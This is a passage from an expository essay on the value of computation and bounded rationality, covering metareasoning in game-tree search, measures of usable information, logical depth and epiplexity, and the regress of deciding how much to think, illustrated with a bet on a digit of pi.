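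The solution is a policy, which can make later computations depend on earlier results. Suppose that in the original pi bet the 80% check costs 0.1 and the full calculation costs 2.3. Either one alone is worth 2.7 after costs. The agent can raise its expected utility to 2.75 by running the check and then doing the full calculation only if the check gives "even". The full calculation is worth more after "even" than after "odd" because accepting wrongly would lose 12, while refusing wrongly would only miss a win of 10.

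### When to stop

Hay and colleagues prove that when every computation has the same cost c, the optimal policy's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. In the two-digit bet, this bound is 5/1 = 5. A policy that computed more than this on average would cost more than perfect information is worth, so the agent would do better not to compute at all.

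The limit applies only to the average. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between an act that succeeds half the time and another whose success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. It can simulate the second act as often as it likes. After s simulated successes and f failures, the odds in favour of the higher rate are 2^(s−f) to 1, so only the difference between successes and failures matters.

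Suppose a success is worth 1 and each simulation costs 0.005. The agent should then continue until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. Whenever they are level, there is a 4/9 chance that they will be level again two simulations later. (Hay and colleagues give 1/3, which seems to be a slip.) Knowing the true rate would be worth only 1/12, or about 17 simulations, yet roughly one run in 660 takes 18 or more. An agent in such a run has spent more than knowing the true rate would be worth, but if successes and failures are level it should still continue, because it can't recover the money and faces the same choice as at the start.

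The one-step rule still has some use as a guide to stopping. If it favours another computation, so does the optimal policy, because a computation that would be worth running as the last one is worth at least as much when others may follow. If the rule favours stopping, the agent can rely on it only if it would also favour stopping in every state that further computing could lead to. The two-digit bet fails this test, because after one digit the rule favours computing the other. An agent that has run the 80% check in the pi bet passes it, because only the full calculation remains, and that still costs 4, which is more than it is worth.

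Hay and colleagues use this result to limit the number of simulations an agent should run in a common case. One act succeeds with a known probability λ, and the other has an unknown success rate that is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Each new simulation of the second act shifts the agent's estimate less than the one before, and after n of them, another is worth at most λ(1 − λ)/(n + 3). Once this bound falls below c, it stays below, so the agent should stop. The agent therefore never needs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, which is 247 when c is 0.001.

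With many acts to compare, the exact solution is usually too hard to compute. Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered" policy for cases where each computation bears on only one act. It calculates a computation's value by allowing for any number of further computations about the same act, but none about other acts. This policy can handle the two-digit bet because both digits bear on whether to accept. In tests with 25 acts of unknown quality, the blinkered policy had the lowest average regret, defined as the shortfall from the best act plus a penalty for computing. The one-step policy stopped improving as the penalty per simulation fell, because it quickly reached a point where no single result could change its choice.

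### Simulations and slot machines

Programs that play games like Go often estimate how good a move is by playing out many random continuations. In 2006, Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced UCT, a widely used method for choosing which continuations to try. It uses ideas from the theory of bandit problems, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each pull provides information about a machine but also affects the gambler's winnings, so a good strategy avoids machines that seem poor.

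Hay and colleagues argue that a bandit problem is the wrong model for choosing which computations to run. Simulating a terrible move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so a low estimate is no reason to skip a move if another simulation might change the program's choice. Bandit methods also assume an endless series of pulls and have no rule for when to stop simulating and act.

The two problems also differ mathematically. John Gittins showed that in a standard bandit problem, the gambler can give each machine a score based only on that machine's own record and always play the one with the highest score. Hay and colleagues show that no such score exists for computations. In their example, act 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and act 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with equal odds in each case. A third act has a known value, and finding out the value of act 1 or act 2 subtracts 0.2 from the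 payoff.

If the third act is worth 0, the agent should look at act 1 first, because doing so improves on choosing immediately by 0.05, compared with 0.0125 for act 2. If the third act is worth 1, it should look at act 2 first, for a gain of 0.2, compared with 0.1375 for act 1. Acts 1 and 2 are the same in both cases, but in the second case the agent has a better alternative if act 2 turns out to be worth only 0.25, so it gains more from finding that out.

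Hay and colleagues tested the approach in Go by modifying Pachi, a strong program at the time. Their version used estimates of the value of information to choose simulations for the immediate move, and UCT for the moves after it. It stopped when another simulation seemed worth too little, and saved the unused simulations for later turns. On a 9×9 board, with 10,000 simulated games per move, it won up to 64% of its games against the UCT version. The advantage was greatest at intermediate budgets, because stopping early led to bad moves when there were very few simulations, and the saved simulations added little when there were very many.

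### Static and dynamic values

The Go program valued simulations only for their effect on the next move. Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, extend the method to choices further ahead. MCTS, or Monte Carlo tree search, is the family of methods that includes UCT. They assume that the program has a complete model of its environment's rules and probabilities, so the only uncertainty about how good a move is comes from computing not yet done.

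The opening example has two rooms, one containing two boxes and the other five. Each box holds an unknown amount of money, and the agent must choose a room and then take one box. Suppose each box is equally likely to hold 100 or nothing. If the agent has to pick blindly, both rooms are worth 50. If it can look inside all the boxes after entering, it gets 100 unless every box is empty, so the small room is worth 75 and the large one about 97.

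The static value of each room is 50, calculated as if the agent will learn nothing more before its later choices. The dynamic values are 75 and 97, calculated as if it will learn everything relevant first. The earlier *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) attributes the difference to "optionality", since an agent that expects to learn more should value being able to change its plans. Sezener and Dayan prove that for any finite number of further computations, the true value lies between the static and dynamic values. For example, an agent that can look into just one of the five boxes should expect 75.

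One definition of the value of a computation is the expected value of the best first move after the computation, minus the value of the best first move before it. This definition doesn't subtract anything for the resources the computation uses. Hay and colleagues' Go program used an older formula, which counts a computation as valuable only if it might change the first move.

Suppose the agent can turn left for a guaranteed payoff of 40, or turn right into the room with two boxes, and can look into one of the boxes first. It will turn right whatever it sees, because the room is worth at least 50 even if that box is empty. The older formula therefore gives looking a value of 0. But if this is the agent's only chance to look, looking raises its expected payoff from 50 to 75, because it can use what it sees to choose which box to open. With static values, Sezener and Dayan's formula correctly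 gives 25 in this case. With dynamic values it gives 0, which is correct if the agent will be able to look without reducing its payoff once it is in the room.

Sezener and Dayan prove that a program using the older formula with static values may never find the best move, however long it computes. A program using their formula, with either static or dynamic values, will find it given unlimited computing. The proof assumes that each computation is a noisy measurement of how good some later position is. Computing one digit in the two-digit bet is not such a measurement, and it leaves both the static and the dynamic value of accepting at −1. A program that chose one computation at a time using either value would therefore still give up at the start.

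They tested their programs on two problems. The first was a tree of left and right turns leading to 128 possible rewards, in which the program moved in its chosen direction only 75% of the time. It could take at most 128 samples, or an average of one per reward. When the rewards were correlated, the static version beat every competitor, including UCT and Hay and colleagues' method. Part of this lead came from the correlations, which the other methods could not use. When the rewards were uncorrelated, it tied with a Bayesian version of UCT and beat the rest.

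The second problem was peg solitaire on a 4×4 board with nine pegs, where the aim is to remove as many pegs as possible. The static version did best with small computing budgets. With large ones, the dynamic version matched Thompson sampling and beat all the other methods. This fits the definitions, since a program with little computing left will learn almost nothing more before its later moves, while one with a lot left will learn most of what matters.

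In these comparisons, each program ran the same number of simulations. The comparisons didn't count the computation used to choose which simulation to run, which can be considerable. Sezener and Dayan acknowledge that their method may be worthwhile only when the simulations themselves take a lot of computation.

### Running a step and being told its result

The value of computation is the price worth putting on running a step, whereas Halpern and Pass's measure is the price worth putting on being told something. Both can use the same set of plans, because a plan that computes, looks at the result and then decides whether to continue is also a program in Halpern and Pass's sense. With all running costs counted, the value of computing c is:

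expected utility of the best plan that starts by running c − expected utility of acting now

This value is negative if the step uses up more utility than it can add. Halpern and Pass's measure is never negative. It subtracts the expected utility of the best plan without the information, and that plan may itself involve computing.

In the pi bet where the 80% check costs 1 and the full calculation costs 4, running the full calculation is worth 1. Being told the parity is worth 3.2, because the agent gets 5 instead of running the check and expecting 1.8. Being told the check's output is worth 1, because the agent saves the cost of running it.

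Computing a digit can be worth more or less than learning it for free. If each digit in the two-digit bet costs 1 to compute, computing the first is worth 3. Learning it for free is worth only 1, because the agent would have computed it anyway and saves only that cost. If each digit costs 3, computing both would cost 6 for a return of 5, so computing the first is worth −1 and the agent should refuse the bet. Learning the first digit for free is then worth 2, because the agent can compute the second for 3 and get the full return of 5.

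## Measuring how informative a computation is, apart from any decision

All these values depend on the stakes. If the agent stood to win 1 or lose 1.2 on the pi bet, instead of 10 or 12, learning the parity would be worth 0.5 instead of 5, although the agent would learn the same thing. A computation's informativeness is how much learning its output changes a bounded predictor's credences about another computation, regardless of the stakes. Someone who doesn't yet know which decisions they will face might prefer such a measure. Several exist, though most were invented for other purposes.

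### How one output changes a predictor's credences

Suppose a predictor assigns probabilities to the outputs of computations, and let K be the list of outputs it already has. A logical inductor could play this role, with its current prices as the probabilities. To find out how informative computation X is about computation Y, we compare the predictor's credences about Y before and after adding X's output, x, to the list:

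P(Y, given K) and P(Y, given K and X = x)

One way to measure the change is by entropy, the average of log₂(1/p) over the possible outputs. It is 1 bit when two outputs are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. In the pi bet, the check that is right 80% of the time reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0.72, so it provides 0.28 bits. Another measure is total variation, the largest change in credence for any claim about the output, which is 0.3 here.

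The choice between measures matters when a result makes the predictor less sure. If its credence in "even" falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1, so X's informativeness is negative when measured by the reduction in entropy. A third measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averages log₂(new credence/old credence) using the new credences. It is never negative, and here it is 0.74 bits.

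Before running X, the predictor can only average over the outputs it thinks possible. If it only conditions on what it learns, the average fall in entropy and the average divergence both equal the mutual information between X and Y, the standard measure of how much one unknown reveals about another. But a bounded predictor can also use a result to redirect its effort.

Suppose X and Y are unrelated, difficult computations that each output 0 or 1, and the predictor gives each output a credence of 0.5. A third computation, Z, runs both and outputs their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if the results differ and 0 if they match. Learning Y's output doesn't change the predictor's credences about Z. If Y is 1, for example, then Z is 0 exactly when X is 1, which still has a credence of 0.5. The mutual information between Y and Z is therefore 0.

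However, a predictor that is given Y's output can spend all its time on X. If X is 1, the predictor's credence that Z is 0 might rise to 0.8, in which case learning Y has provided 0.28 bits about Z. This seems right, because Y's output made Z easier to predict.

The two-digit bet has the same structure, since the sum is even exactly when the two parities match. At the same stakes, an agent that knows Y expects to reach a credence of 0.8 that the sum is even or 0.8 that it is odd, so learning Y is worth 2.8, whereas the single-step formula would give 0.

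The example depends on how much time the predictor gets for each question. Once the predictor knows that Y is 1, "Z is 0" and "X is 1" are equivalent, yet it may give the first a credence of 0.8 and the second 0.5. This is because Z has about twice as much code as X, and the example allows the predictor about twice as long for it. With the same amount of time for X, the predictor would presumably give "X is 1" a credence of 0.8 too.

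### When the predictor knows or reads too much

If a predictor can compute Y by itself, it already assigns the correct output a credence of 1, so no other computation is informative about Y. Even when two programs do the same calculation in different code, neither is informative about the other for a predictor that can compute both outputs. A weaker predictor might also find no connection, because it can't detect that the programs are related. Informativeness therefore depends on the predictor, and there is no obvious standard one to use.

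A long list of known outputs causes another problem. Suppose computing Y takes a million steps and K contains a billion outputs, each of which takes one step to read. A predictor with time to read the list also has time to compute Y a thousand times, so the informativeness of everything falls to 0, even if the list has no bearing on Y. A predictor with much less time might never reach the one entry that would help. A good index could reduce the problem, but someone would have to build it, which largely means deciding which entries bear on Y.

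It is also hard to separate logical from empirical information. Looking at a computer's screen or a published table of digits can reveal the output of a calculation. Someone who already knows Y can also reveal it by choosing which facts to pass on, for example by sending one irrelevant output if Y is 0 and a different one if Y is 1. A predictor that takes this choice into account learns Y from an otherwise unrelated output.

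### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the single predictor with a set of permitted ones, which they call a predictive family V. Each predictor f takes either an input x or a blank, written ∅, and returns probabilities for Y. The family must satisfy a condition called optional ignorance: whatever probabilities a predictor in V can give, some predictor in V gives them regardless of the input. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average surprise that any permitted predictor can achieve:

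H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

H_V(Y | ∅) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[∅](y)]

Usable information is the difference the input makes:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

V-information is never negative, because a predictor can ignore its input. It is 0 if X and Y are independent. If V contains every possible predictor, it equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with normally distributed errors of a fixed size, it is proportional to R², the share of variance that a linear regression explains.

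These are averages over many cases. *Data Checklist* and other later work apply the measure to whole datasets, while *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also uses a version for single cases, whose values can be negative. In the pi bet, the 80% check raises the credence in the true parity from 0.5 to 0.8 when it is right, a gain of 0.68 bits, and lowers it to 0.2 when it is wrong, a loss of 1.32 bits. The average is again 0.28 bits.

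Computation can increase usable information. In Xu and colleagues' example, someone has messages encrypted with RSA and wants to predict something about their content. The encrypted text determines the plain text, so the two have the same mutual information with the content. But a program that processes language can predict almost nothing from the encrypted text and a good deal from the plain text.

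Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing X cannot increase its mutual information with Y. *Data Checklist* (2024) says there is no violation, since processing only makes existing information more usable. The second description is more careful, because the theorem concerns mutual information, which hasn't changed.

Usable information is also asymmetric. Two large primes give a fast predictor a lot of usable information about their product, but the product gives it little about the primes, even though the product determines them.

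An advantage of the measure is that it can be estimated from data. Xu and colleagues prove that if V is not too complex, the estimation error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so quadrupling the examples halves the error.

However, the definition fails for a single mathematical fact, just as advice to run the best program does. If Y is the parity of one particular digit of pi, V will normally include one predictor that gives "even" with certainty and another that gives "odd" with certainty. One of them is correct, so H_V(Y | ∅) is 0 and no computation can be informative. The measure needs a range of cases, such as digits at randomly chosen late positions. If fast programs can't predict late digits, the position provides almost no usable information about the parity, and calculating the digit provides a full bit.

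The encryption example has a similar weakness. It works because V contains only language-processing functions. If V contained every fast program, and all the messages used the same key, V would include a program with the private key built in, and the encrypted text would be fully usable. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out more generally that V limits how long a predictor may run but not how long it takes to find one.

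### Logical depth

Charles Bennett introduced logical depth in 1988 to measure how much computation an object's history probably involved. It builds on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string of bits. Bennett treats short programs as the most plausible explanations of a string, by analogy with Occam's razor. A string is deep if every program that plausibly explains it takes a long time to run.

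In the form given in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), a string is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that outputs it in fewer than d steps is at least s bits longer than it needs to be, in the sense that a shorter program could generate that program. An alternative definition from Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, supposes that coin tosses determine the program. Let P(x) be the probability that it outputs x and stops, and P_t(x) the probability that it does so within t steps. Then x is t-deep with b bits of confidence if

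P_t(x) / P(x) < 2^(−b)

With b = 10, fewer than one in 1,024 of the ways of producing x, weighted by probability, are that fast.

A string of a million zeros is shallow because a short loop prints it quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow, because the shortest program essentially contains the whole string and just prints it, which is also quick. The second million digits of pi might be deep, because a short, slow program produces them and nobody knows of a short, fast one, but Bennett notes that this is unproven.

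Under the "slow growth law", a fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow string into a deep one, and a fast random process is very unlikely to. But two shallow strings can be deep together. For example, XORing a deep string x with a random string r of the same length gives a string y. Both r and y look like coin tosses and are almost certainly shallow, but XORing them quickly recovers x, so the pair is deep. The depths of the parts therefore don't add up to the depth of the whole, as with the value of the hints in the factoring example.

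For an agent that already knows something, relative depth is more useful. A string y is deep relative to x if every near-shortest program that computes y from x is slow. Bennett also calls an object "wise" if it is deep and makes a large, interesting family of other deep objects shallow relative to it. A table of answers to hard problems would qualify if one could look up the answers quickly. These ideas are close to the intuitive notion of a computation worth storing.

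*Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (Antunes, Matos and colleagues, 2008) describes depth as a trade-off between computation time and how far a program exceeds the shortest possible length. Depth therefore can't be used to assess the pi bet, where the answer is a single bit. A program that prints the right bit is both very short and very fast, so the parity is shallow however long it takes to calculate. There is also no general method for measuring depth, because one can prove, with great effort, that a deep string is deep, but can't prove that a shallow string is shallow.

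### Separating structure from apparent randomness

Finzi and colleagues ask how much a bounded observer can learn from a dataset. They start from the minimum description length principle, under which the best model minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the model and to encode the data using it.

Let X be a random string of n bits, which might represent a whole dataset. The permitted models are programs that can calculate the probability of any such string, and draw samples, within T(n) steps. The best one is

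P* = the program P that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The two parts of this minimum have separate names:

S_T(X) = |P*|, the epiplexity

H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], the time-bounded entropy

Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", measures the structure that the observer can extract, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to the observer. A million coin tosses have a time-bounded entropy of about a million bits but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every string the same probability. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either.

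A pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string, shows how much the time limit matters. If the seed has 256 bits, the output has at most 256 bits of ordinary entropy, however long it is. But no fast program can tell the output of a secure generator from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output's time-bounded entropy is nearly as large as its length and that its epiplexity is close to a constant. This means that, for a time-limited observer, a deterministic computation has created randomness without creating structure.

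The order of the data also matters for a bounded observer. Ordinary entropy is the same whether two primes come before or after their product. But a bounded observer can predict the product exactly from the primes, while the primes look nearly random to it even after it has the product. Finzi and colleagues prove a similar result for one-way permutations, rearrangements that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

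The same definitions give a slightly odd result for a million digits of pi taken from a very late position. An observer with time to compute the digits needs only a short program to describe them, so entropy and epiplexity are both small. To an observer without that time, the digits presumably look random, with high entropy and little epiplexity. Extra computing time would therefore lower the entropy, but the epiplexity is small in both cases.

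### Estimating epiplexity from training curves

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks as models. A network reads a dataset as a sequence of tokens (small pieces such as parts of words), predicts each one and then adjusts itself. Its loss on a token is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Their simpler estimate of epiplexity is the area under the loss curve above the final loss:

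|P| ≈ Σᵢ (loss on token i at the time − loss of the final model on token i)

Suppose a network trains on five batches of 1,000 tokens, with average losses of 5, 3, 2, 2 and 2 bits per token. The loss on the first batch is 3 bits per token above the final loss, and the loss on the second is 1 bit above it, so the estimated epiplexity is 4,000 bits. Encoding another 5,000 tokens with the trained network would take 10,000 bits, so that is the estimate of their time-bounded entropy. If the data were random, the loss would never fall and the estimated epiplexity would be 0.

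This estimate relies on a heuristic argument and doesn't give a firm upper bound. A more rigorous method trains a student network on data generated by a teacher network and sums the divergence between their predictions at each step. This gives the length of an actual code for reconstructing the student, but typically takes 2 to 10 times as long as the simpler estimate. The simpler estimate is usually several times higher, though the two methods tend to rank datasets similarly. In both, the time limit covers training the network as well as running it, which addresses Finzi and colleagues' objection to usable information.

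They tested the measures on cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Networks had to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, the networks learned the task quickly, and both entropy and epiplexity were low. Under rule 30, the networks made no progress, so entropy was at its maximum and there was no epiplexity. Under rule 54, the loss fell slowly with more computing, and epiplexity was high. The three rules are about equally simple, so the differences come from what an observer with limited computing power can learn from the results.

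More computing doesn't always reveal more structure. In another experiment with rule 54, epiplexity at first rose with the networks' computing budget, probably because they were learning how patterns move and collide. Above a certain budget, a network that worked through the intermediate steps did better, and the epiplexity dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues think this network had probably learned the simple rule and was applying it repeatedly. They expect such drops to be rare in natural data, where nobody has enough computing power to do the equivalent.

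They also compared text from the web, records of chess games and small images. The text had the most epiplexity and the images the least, although the images had the most information in total. Over 99% of the information in the images was random detail, such as the exact values of pixels.

### Comparing bits with the value of a decision

These measures don't reliably track decision value, and one can see this largely from their definitions, without experiments. Suppose a random 256-bit key unlocks a fortune in digital currency. The key and a string of 256 coin tosses that unlocks nothing both have almost no epiplexity, are logically shallow, and have the same time-bounded entropy. The measures depend only on the string itself, so they can't distinguish the two. Conversely, a large archive of chess games may have high epiplexity but be worth nothing to someone whose choices don't involve chess.

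Logical information and usable information are closer to decision value because they measure how informative a computation is about a specified subject. Half of a safe's combination can be informative about the whole combination by both measures. But a computation can be informative about something that makes no difference to the agent, and even when the subject does matter, a computation that provides more bits can be worth less than one that provides fewer.

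Suppose the pi bettor can run a one-sided check, which proves that the digit is even in half the cases where it is, and otherwise gives no result. With probability 0.25 the bettor gets a proof, accepts and wins 10. Otherwise the credence in "even" falls to 1/3 and the bettor refuses. The check is therefore worth 2.5. Before running costs, it compares with the other computations as follows:

| Computation | Bits about the parity | Value in the pi bet |
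| --- | --- | --- |
| Full calculation | 1 | 5 |
| One-sided check | 0.31 | 2.5 |
| Check that is right 80% of the time | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| Check that is right 54% of the time | 0.005 | 0 |

The one-sided check provides more bits than the 80% check but is worth less, because some of that information lowers the bettor's credence in "even" when the bettor would have refused the bet anyway.

Bits measure decision value exactly in one kind of decision, where the agent's only task is to announce probabilities for Y and its payoff is log₂ of the probability it gave to the true answer. Its expected payoff is then minus the entropy of Y, and the value of learning X is the mutual information. If the agent must also choose its program from V before X arrives, and running programs doesn't reduce its payoff, the value is the usable information. This is Halpern and Pass's second measure, for an agent that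 commits to a program in advance, with this logarithmic payoff. Usable information therefore has a utility function built into it, which differs from the one in the pi bet.

Informativeness can still set an upper limit on value. If the agent's present credences equal the average of its later ones, a computation in the pi bet can't be worth more than the average total variation times 22, the difference between winning 10 and losing 12. For the 80% check, the limit is 0.3 × 22 = 6.6, compared with an actual value of 2.8. The limit is most useful when it is close to 0, because the agent can then skip the computation without working out its value.

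Depth bears instead on how much computation it takes to find an answer, which limits what an agent should pay to be told it. When the answer is a long string, relative depth gives some idea of how many steps are needed, but not of whether the answer is worth having.

The measures are most promising when the later decisions are unknown, as when a company chooses data to train a general-purpose AI model. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and one with the final position first. The second format had higher epiplexity, probably because inferring the moves from the final position requires a better understanding of the board. After further training, networks trained on either format did about equally well at chess puzzles, but those trained on the second were much better at judging which side was ahead.

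They also examined Adaptive Data Optimization, which favours training data on which a model's loss is falling fastest. It had outperformed ordinary sampling on a set of seven tasks with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and the data it selected had higher estimated epiplexity. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because selecting data on which the loss falls quickly also tends to increase the area under the loss curve. Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task, since a model may learn a lot of structure that the task doesn't need.

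## The regress of deciding how much to think

To run only worthwhile computations, an agent has to know which computations are worthwhile. In the pi bet, the quick check that costs 1 and is right 80% of the time is worth 1.8 after its cost. To work this out, the agent has to know how reliable the check is and do some arithmetic. The formula for the value of computation subtracts nothing for that work.

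### The argument

The difficulty follows from three premises:

- An agent should run a computation only if it is worth its cost.
- To follow this rule, the agent must first estimate what the computation is worth.
- Making that estimate is itself a computation, and it has a cost.

The rule therefore applies to the estimate too. Suppose that estimating the value of the quick check costs 0.2. If the agent would otherwise have refused the bet, the estimate leads it to run the check, so the estimate is worth 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6. If the agent would have run the check anyway, the estimate is worth −0.2. To decide whether to make this estimate, the agent needs a second estimate, which needs a third, and so on, so an agent that insists on justifying every step in advance never starts. This may be the paradox Savage suspected when he asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking.

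The total computation need not be infinite. If each estimate took a tenth as much computation as the calculation it assessed, a calculation that took 4 units would take about 4.44 with all its estimates included. But the agent would still have no first step, and each estimate often takes more computation than the calculation it assesses. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes an agent that subtracts from each policy's utility a penalty for the computation needed to evaluate that policy. Searching for the policy with the highest net utility also takes computation, so by the same logic the agent should subtract a penalty for that search. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) considers an agent that can either plan or work out how long to plan. Working out how long to plan takes appreciably more computation than planning does, and deciding how to divide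 time between the two is harder still.

### Acting well without an estimate

The easiest premise to doubt is that the agent must make an estimate first. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the principle of maximising expected utility specifies which act an agent should choose, but not how the agent should arrive at it. People who brush their teeth out of habit may be doing the best thing they can without comparing it with anything else. Similarly, the quick check is worth running even if the agent runs it out of habit and nobody has worked out that it is worthwhile.

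This breaks the regress, as long as the standard doesn't assume logical omniscience. But it doesn't explain why an agent would run worthwhile computations more often than worthless ones. Doing so by luck hardly seems rational. Someone or something must have done some optimising, and the other replies differ over who does it and what they have to know.

### Good's second type of rationality

Good's "type II" rationality takes into account the time and other resources that thinking uses. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) interprets this as a standard for single decisions. A higher-level process in the agent chooses which computations to run, and these computations select an act. The agent is rational if no other combination of computations and act would have given it more utility.

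Here the agent does the optimising, and it has to know a great deal. If actual results matter, the agent does best in the pi bet by skipping the calculation and giving the right answer, like the one-line programs that happen to print it. If expected results matter, the agent has to solve something like Hay and colleagues' equation for V(s), which can take more computation than the thinking it controls. On this reading, Good's definition includes the computation used in thinking but not the computation used in choosing what to think about.

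Good's method for chess programs was fairly simple but far from optimal. Russell and Subramanian object that an agent required to optimise each decision separately could not justify settling for such a method. The method makes sense only as a policy for many decisions.

### How hard it is to plan one's thinking

*Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) shows that choosing what to compute can take a great deal of effort. When it does, Type II rationality may not be a workable standard.

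In one of their examples, a newspaper company has five hours of computing time to improve its delivery routes in three cities. It knows exactly how much it would save in each city for any amount of computing. The most it can save is 2.5, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it could save 4 by spending all of them on the third city. Because one extra hour can change the whole plan, the company can't build a good schedule by adding an hour at a time to a shorter one.

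Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this kind of problem is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the problem's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The problem is easy if each extra hour on a city saves less than the one before. But many algorithms have a set-up phase that achieves nothing by itself, like computing the first digit in the two-digit bet.

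Uncertainty about what the thinking will reveal makes planning harder. Conitzer and Sandholm imagine a robot at the edge of a gap, which is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Climbing down a staircase is worth 2, jumping over a hole is worth 1 and walking away is worth 0. Any mistake destroys the robot, so it must be certain before it climbs or jumps. It can run three tests:

| Test | "Yes" is possible for | "No" is possible for |
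| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the robot indoors? | staircase | staircase, hole, canyon |
| Does a dropped object make a sound? | staircase, hole | hole, canyon |
| Can the robot walk around the gap? | staircase, hole | staircase, hole, canyon |

Where both answers are possible, they are equally likely. If the robot has time for only one test, it should check whether it is indoors, because no other test can settle the matter alone. This test has an expected utility of 1/3 × 1/2 × 2 = 1/3. If the robot has time for two tests, it should start by dropping an object. If it hears a sound, it should check whether it is indoors. If it hears nothing, it should check whether it can walk around the gap. This plan is worth 5/12, while starting with either of the other tests is worth at most 1/3. The best first test therefore depends on how many tests the robot has time for.

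The general version of this problem is PSPACE-hard, so it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists think some of these problems are harder than any NP-complete problem.

These results make it very unlikely that any general method can always plan an agent's thinking both optimally and quickly. They concern the worst case, though, and a robot with three tests can compare all its plans almost instantly. Conitzer and Sandholm don't intend the results as an argument against metareasoning. One remedy they suggest for future research is "meta-metareasoning" to control the metareasoning, which is the next step of the regress.

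### Following the regress to its limit

In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, the economist Barton Lipman (1991) continues the regress instead of trying to stop it. He starts from an apparent inconsistency in economic models. If an agent is too limited to choose the best act, it seems odd to assume it can choose the best procedure for choosing acts. Adding a procedure for choosing that procedure only moves the problem up a level.

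Lipman shows that continuing the series transfinitely, or beyond every finite level, produces a model of how the agent perceives all its options, including every way of refining its perceptions. In the pi bet, these would include accepting, refusing, calculating the digit, and estimating whether to calculate it. The series has then reached a fixed point, because asking once more how to choose is already one of the options. The agent must choose whatever it perceives as best, since preferring more thought means preferring another option on the same list.

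The agent again optimises, but it only needs to know how its options look to it. This is a good defence of economists who model limited agents as optimisers, but it is less useful to an agent that wants advice. An agent that wrongly sees every way of thinking about the digit as worthless will refuse the bet, and will still have chosen what it perceives as its best option. The agent is also assumed to have these perceptions without doing any computation, like the probabilities in Halpern and Pass's model.

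### Choosing what to attend to next

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, say more about what an agent perceives and how thinking changes it. They represent a state of mind by several probability functions, each of which guides the agent's choices in particular conditions. For example, someone may spell "dreamt" correctly in an essay but be unable to think of the word when stuck on a crossword entry that ends in "MT".

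Elga and Rayo divide the mind in this way because a single set of credences can't respect every obvious entailment without also respecting many that aren't obvious. Suppose A₁ obviously entails A₂, A₂ obviously entails A₃, and so on up to Aₙ. If the agent's credence never falls from one claim to the next, its credence in Aₙ is at least as high as its credence in A₁, even if proving Aₙ from A₁ takes many steps. They therefore require only that, in each condition, the agent respects the obvious logical connections among the sentences it is attending to. When it attends to new sentences, it learns new connections and conditions on them.

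In their main example, Moriarty offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if the following sentence is true, where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W))

The first part is true exactly when S is, and the last part exactly when W is. The middle part denies that both are true, so the whole sentence is a contradiction. Watson can't see this immediately. Suppose his credence in the sentence is 0.2. His expected gain from accepting the bet is 0.2 × £100 − £5 = £15. If he could first find out whether the sentence is true, he would accept only if it was, and his expected gain would be 0.2 × £95 = £19. Thinking it through is therefore worth £4 to him, before subtracting the effort.

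Watson works through the sentence one part at a time. Choosing what to attend to next is a choice like any other, so he should maximise expected utility. If he thinks examining a new part is more likely to give him a useful insight than recalling a sweet childhood memory, he should examine that part.

Watson doesn't have to calculate these expected utilities. According to Elga and Rayo, a theorist ascribes the probabilities to him from outside and checks whether his choices fit them. Watson needs only the obvious logic and some expectation of where insight is likely to come from. Even the obvious logic can be demanding. Suppose a card player attends to the sentences "the card is an ace" and "the card is a heart". If her credences are 4/52 in the first, 13/52 in the second and 1/52 in both together, she must immediately have a credence of 16/52 that at least one is true. Elga and Rayo credit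 this example to Sinan Dogramaci and accept that a realistic model would require less.

They don't claim to have solved the regress. They concede that at some point an agent must "plump" for an option without weighing the pros and cons of the process that led to it. This is surely right, but their theory doesn't explain why some agents plump better than others.

### Leaving the optimising to a designer

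One explanation is that somebody else did the weighing in advance. Russell and Subramanian call an agent bounded-optimal if its program does at least as well as any other program that its machine can run:

l_opt = the program l that maximises V(l, M, E), among all programs that machine M can run

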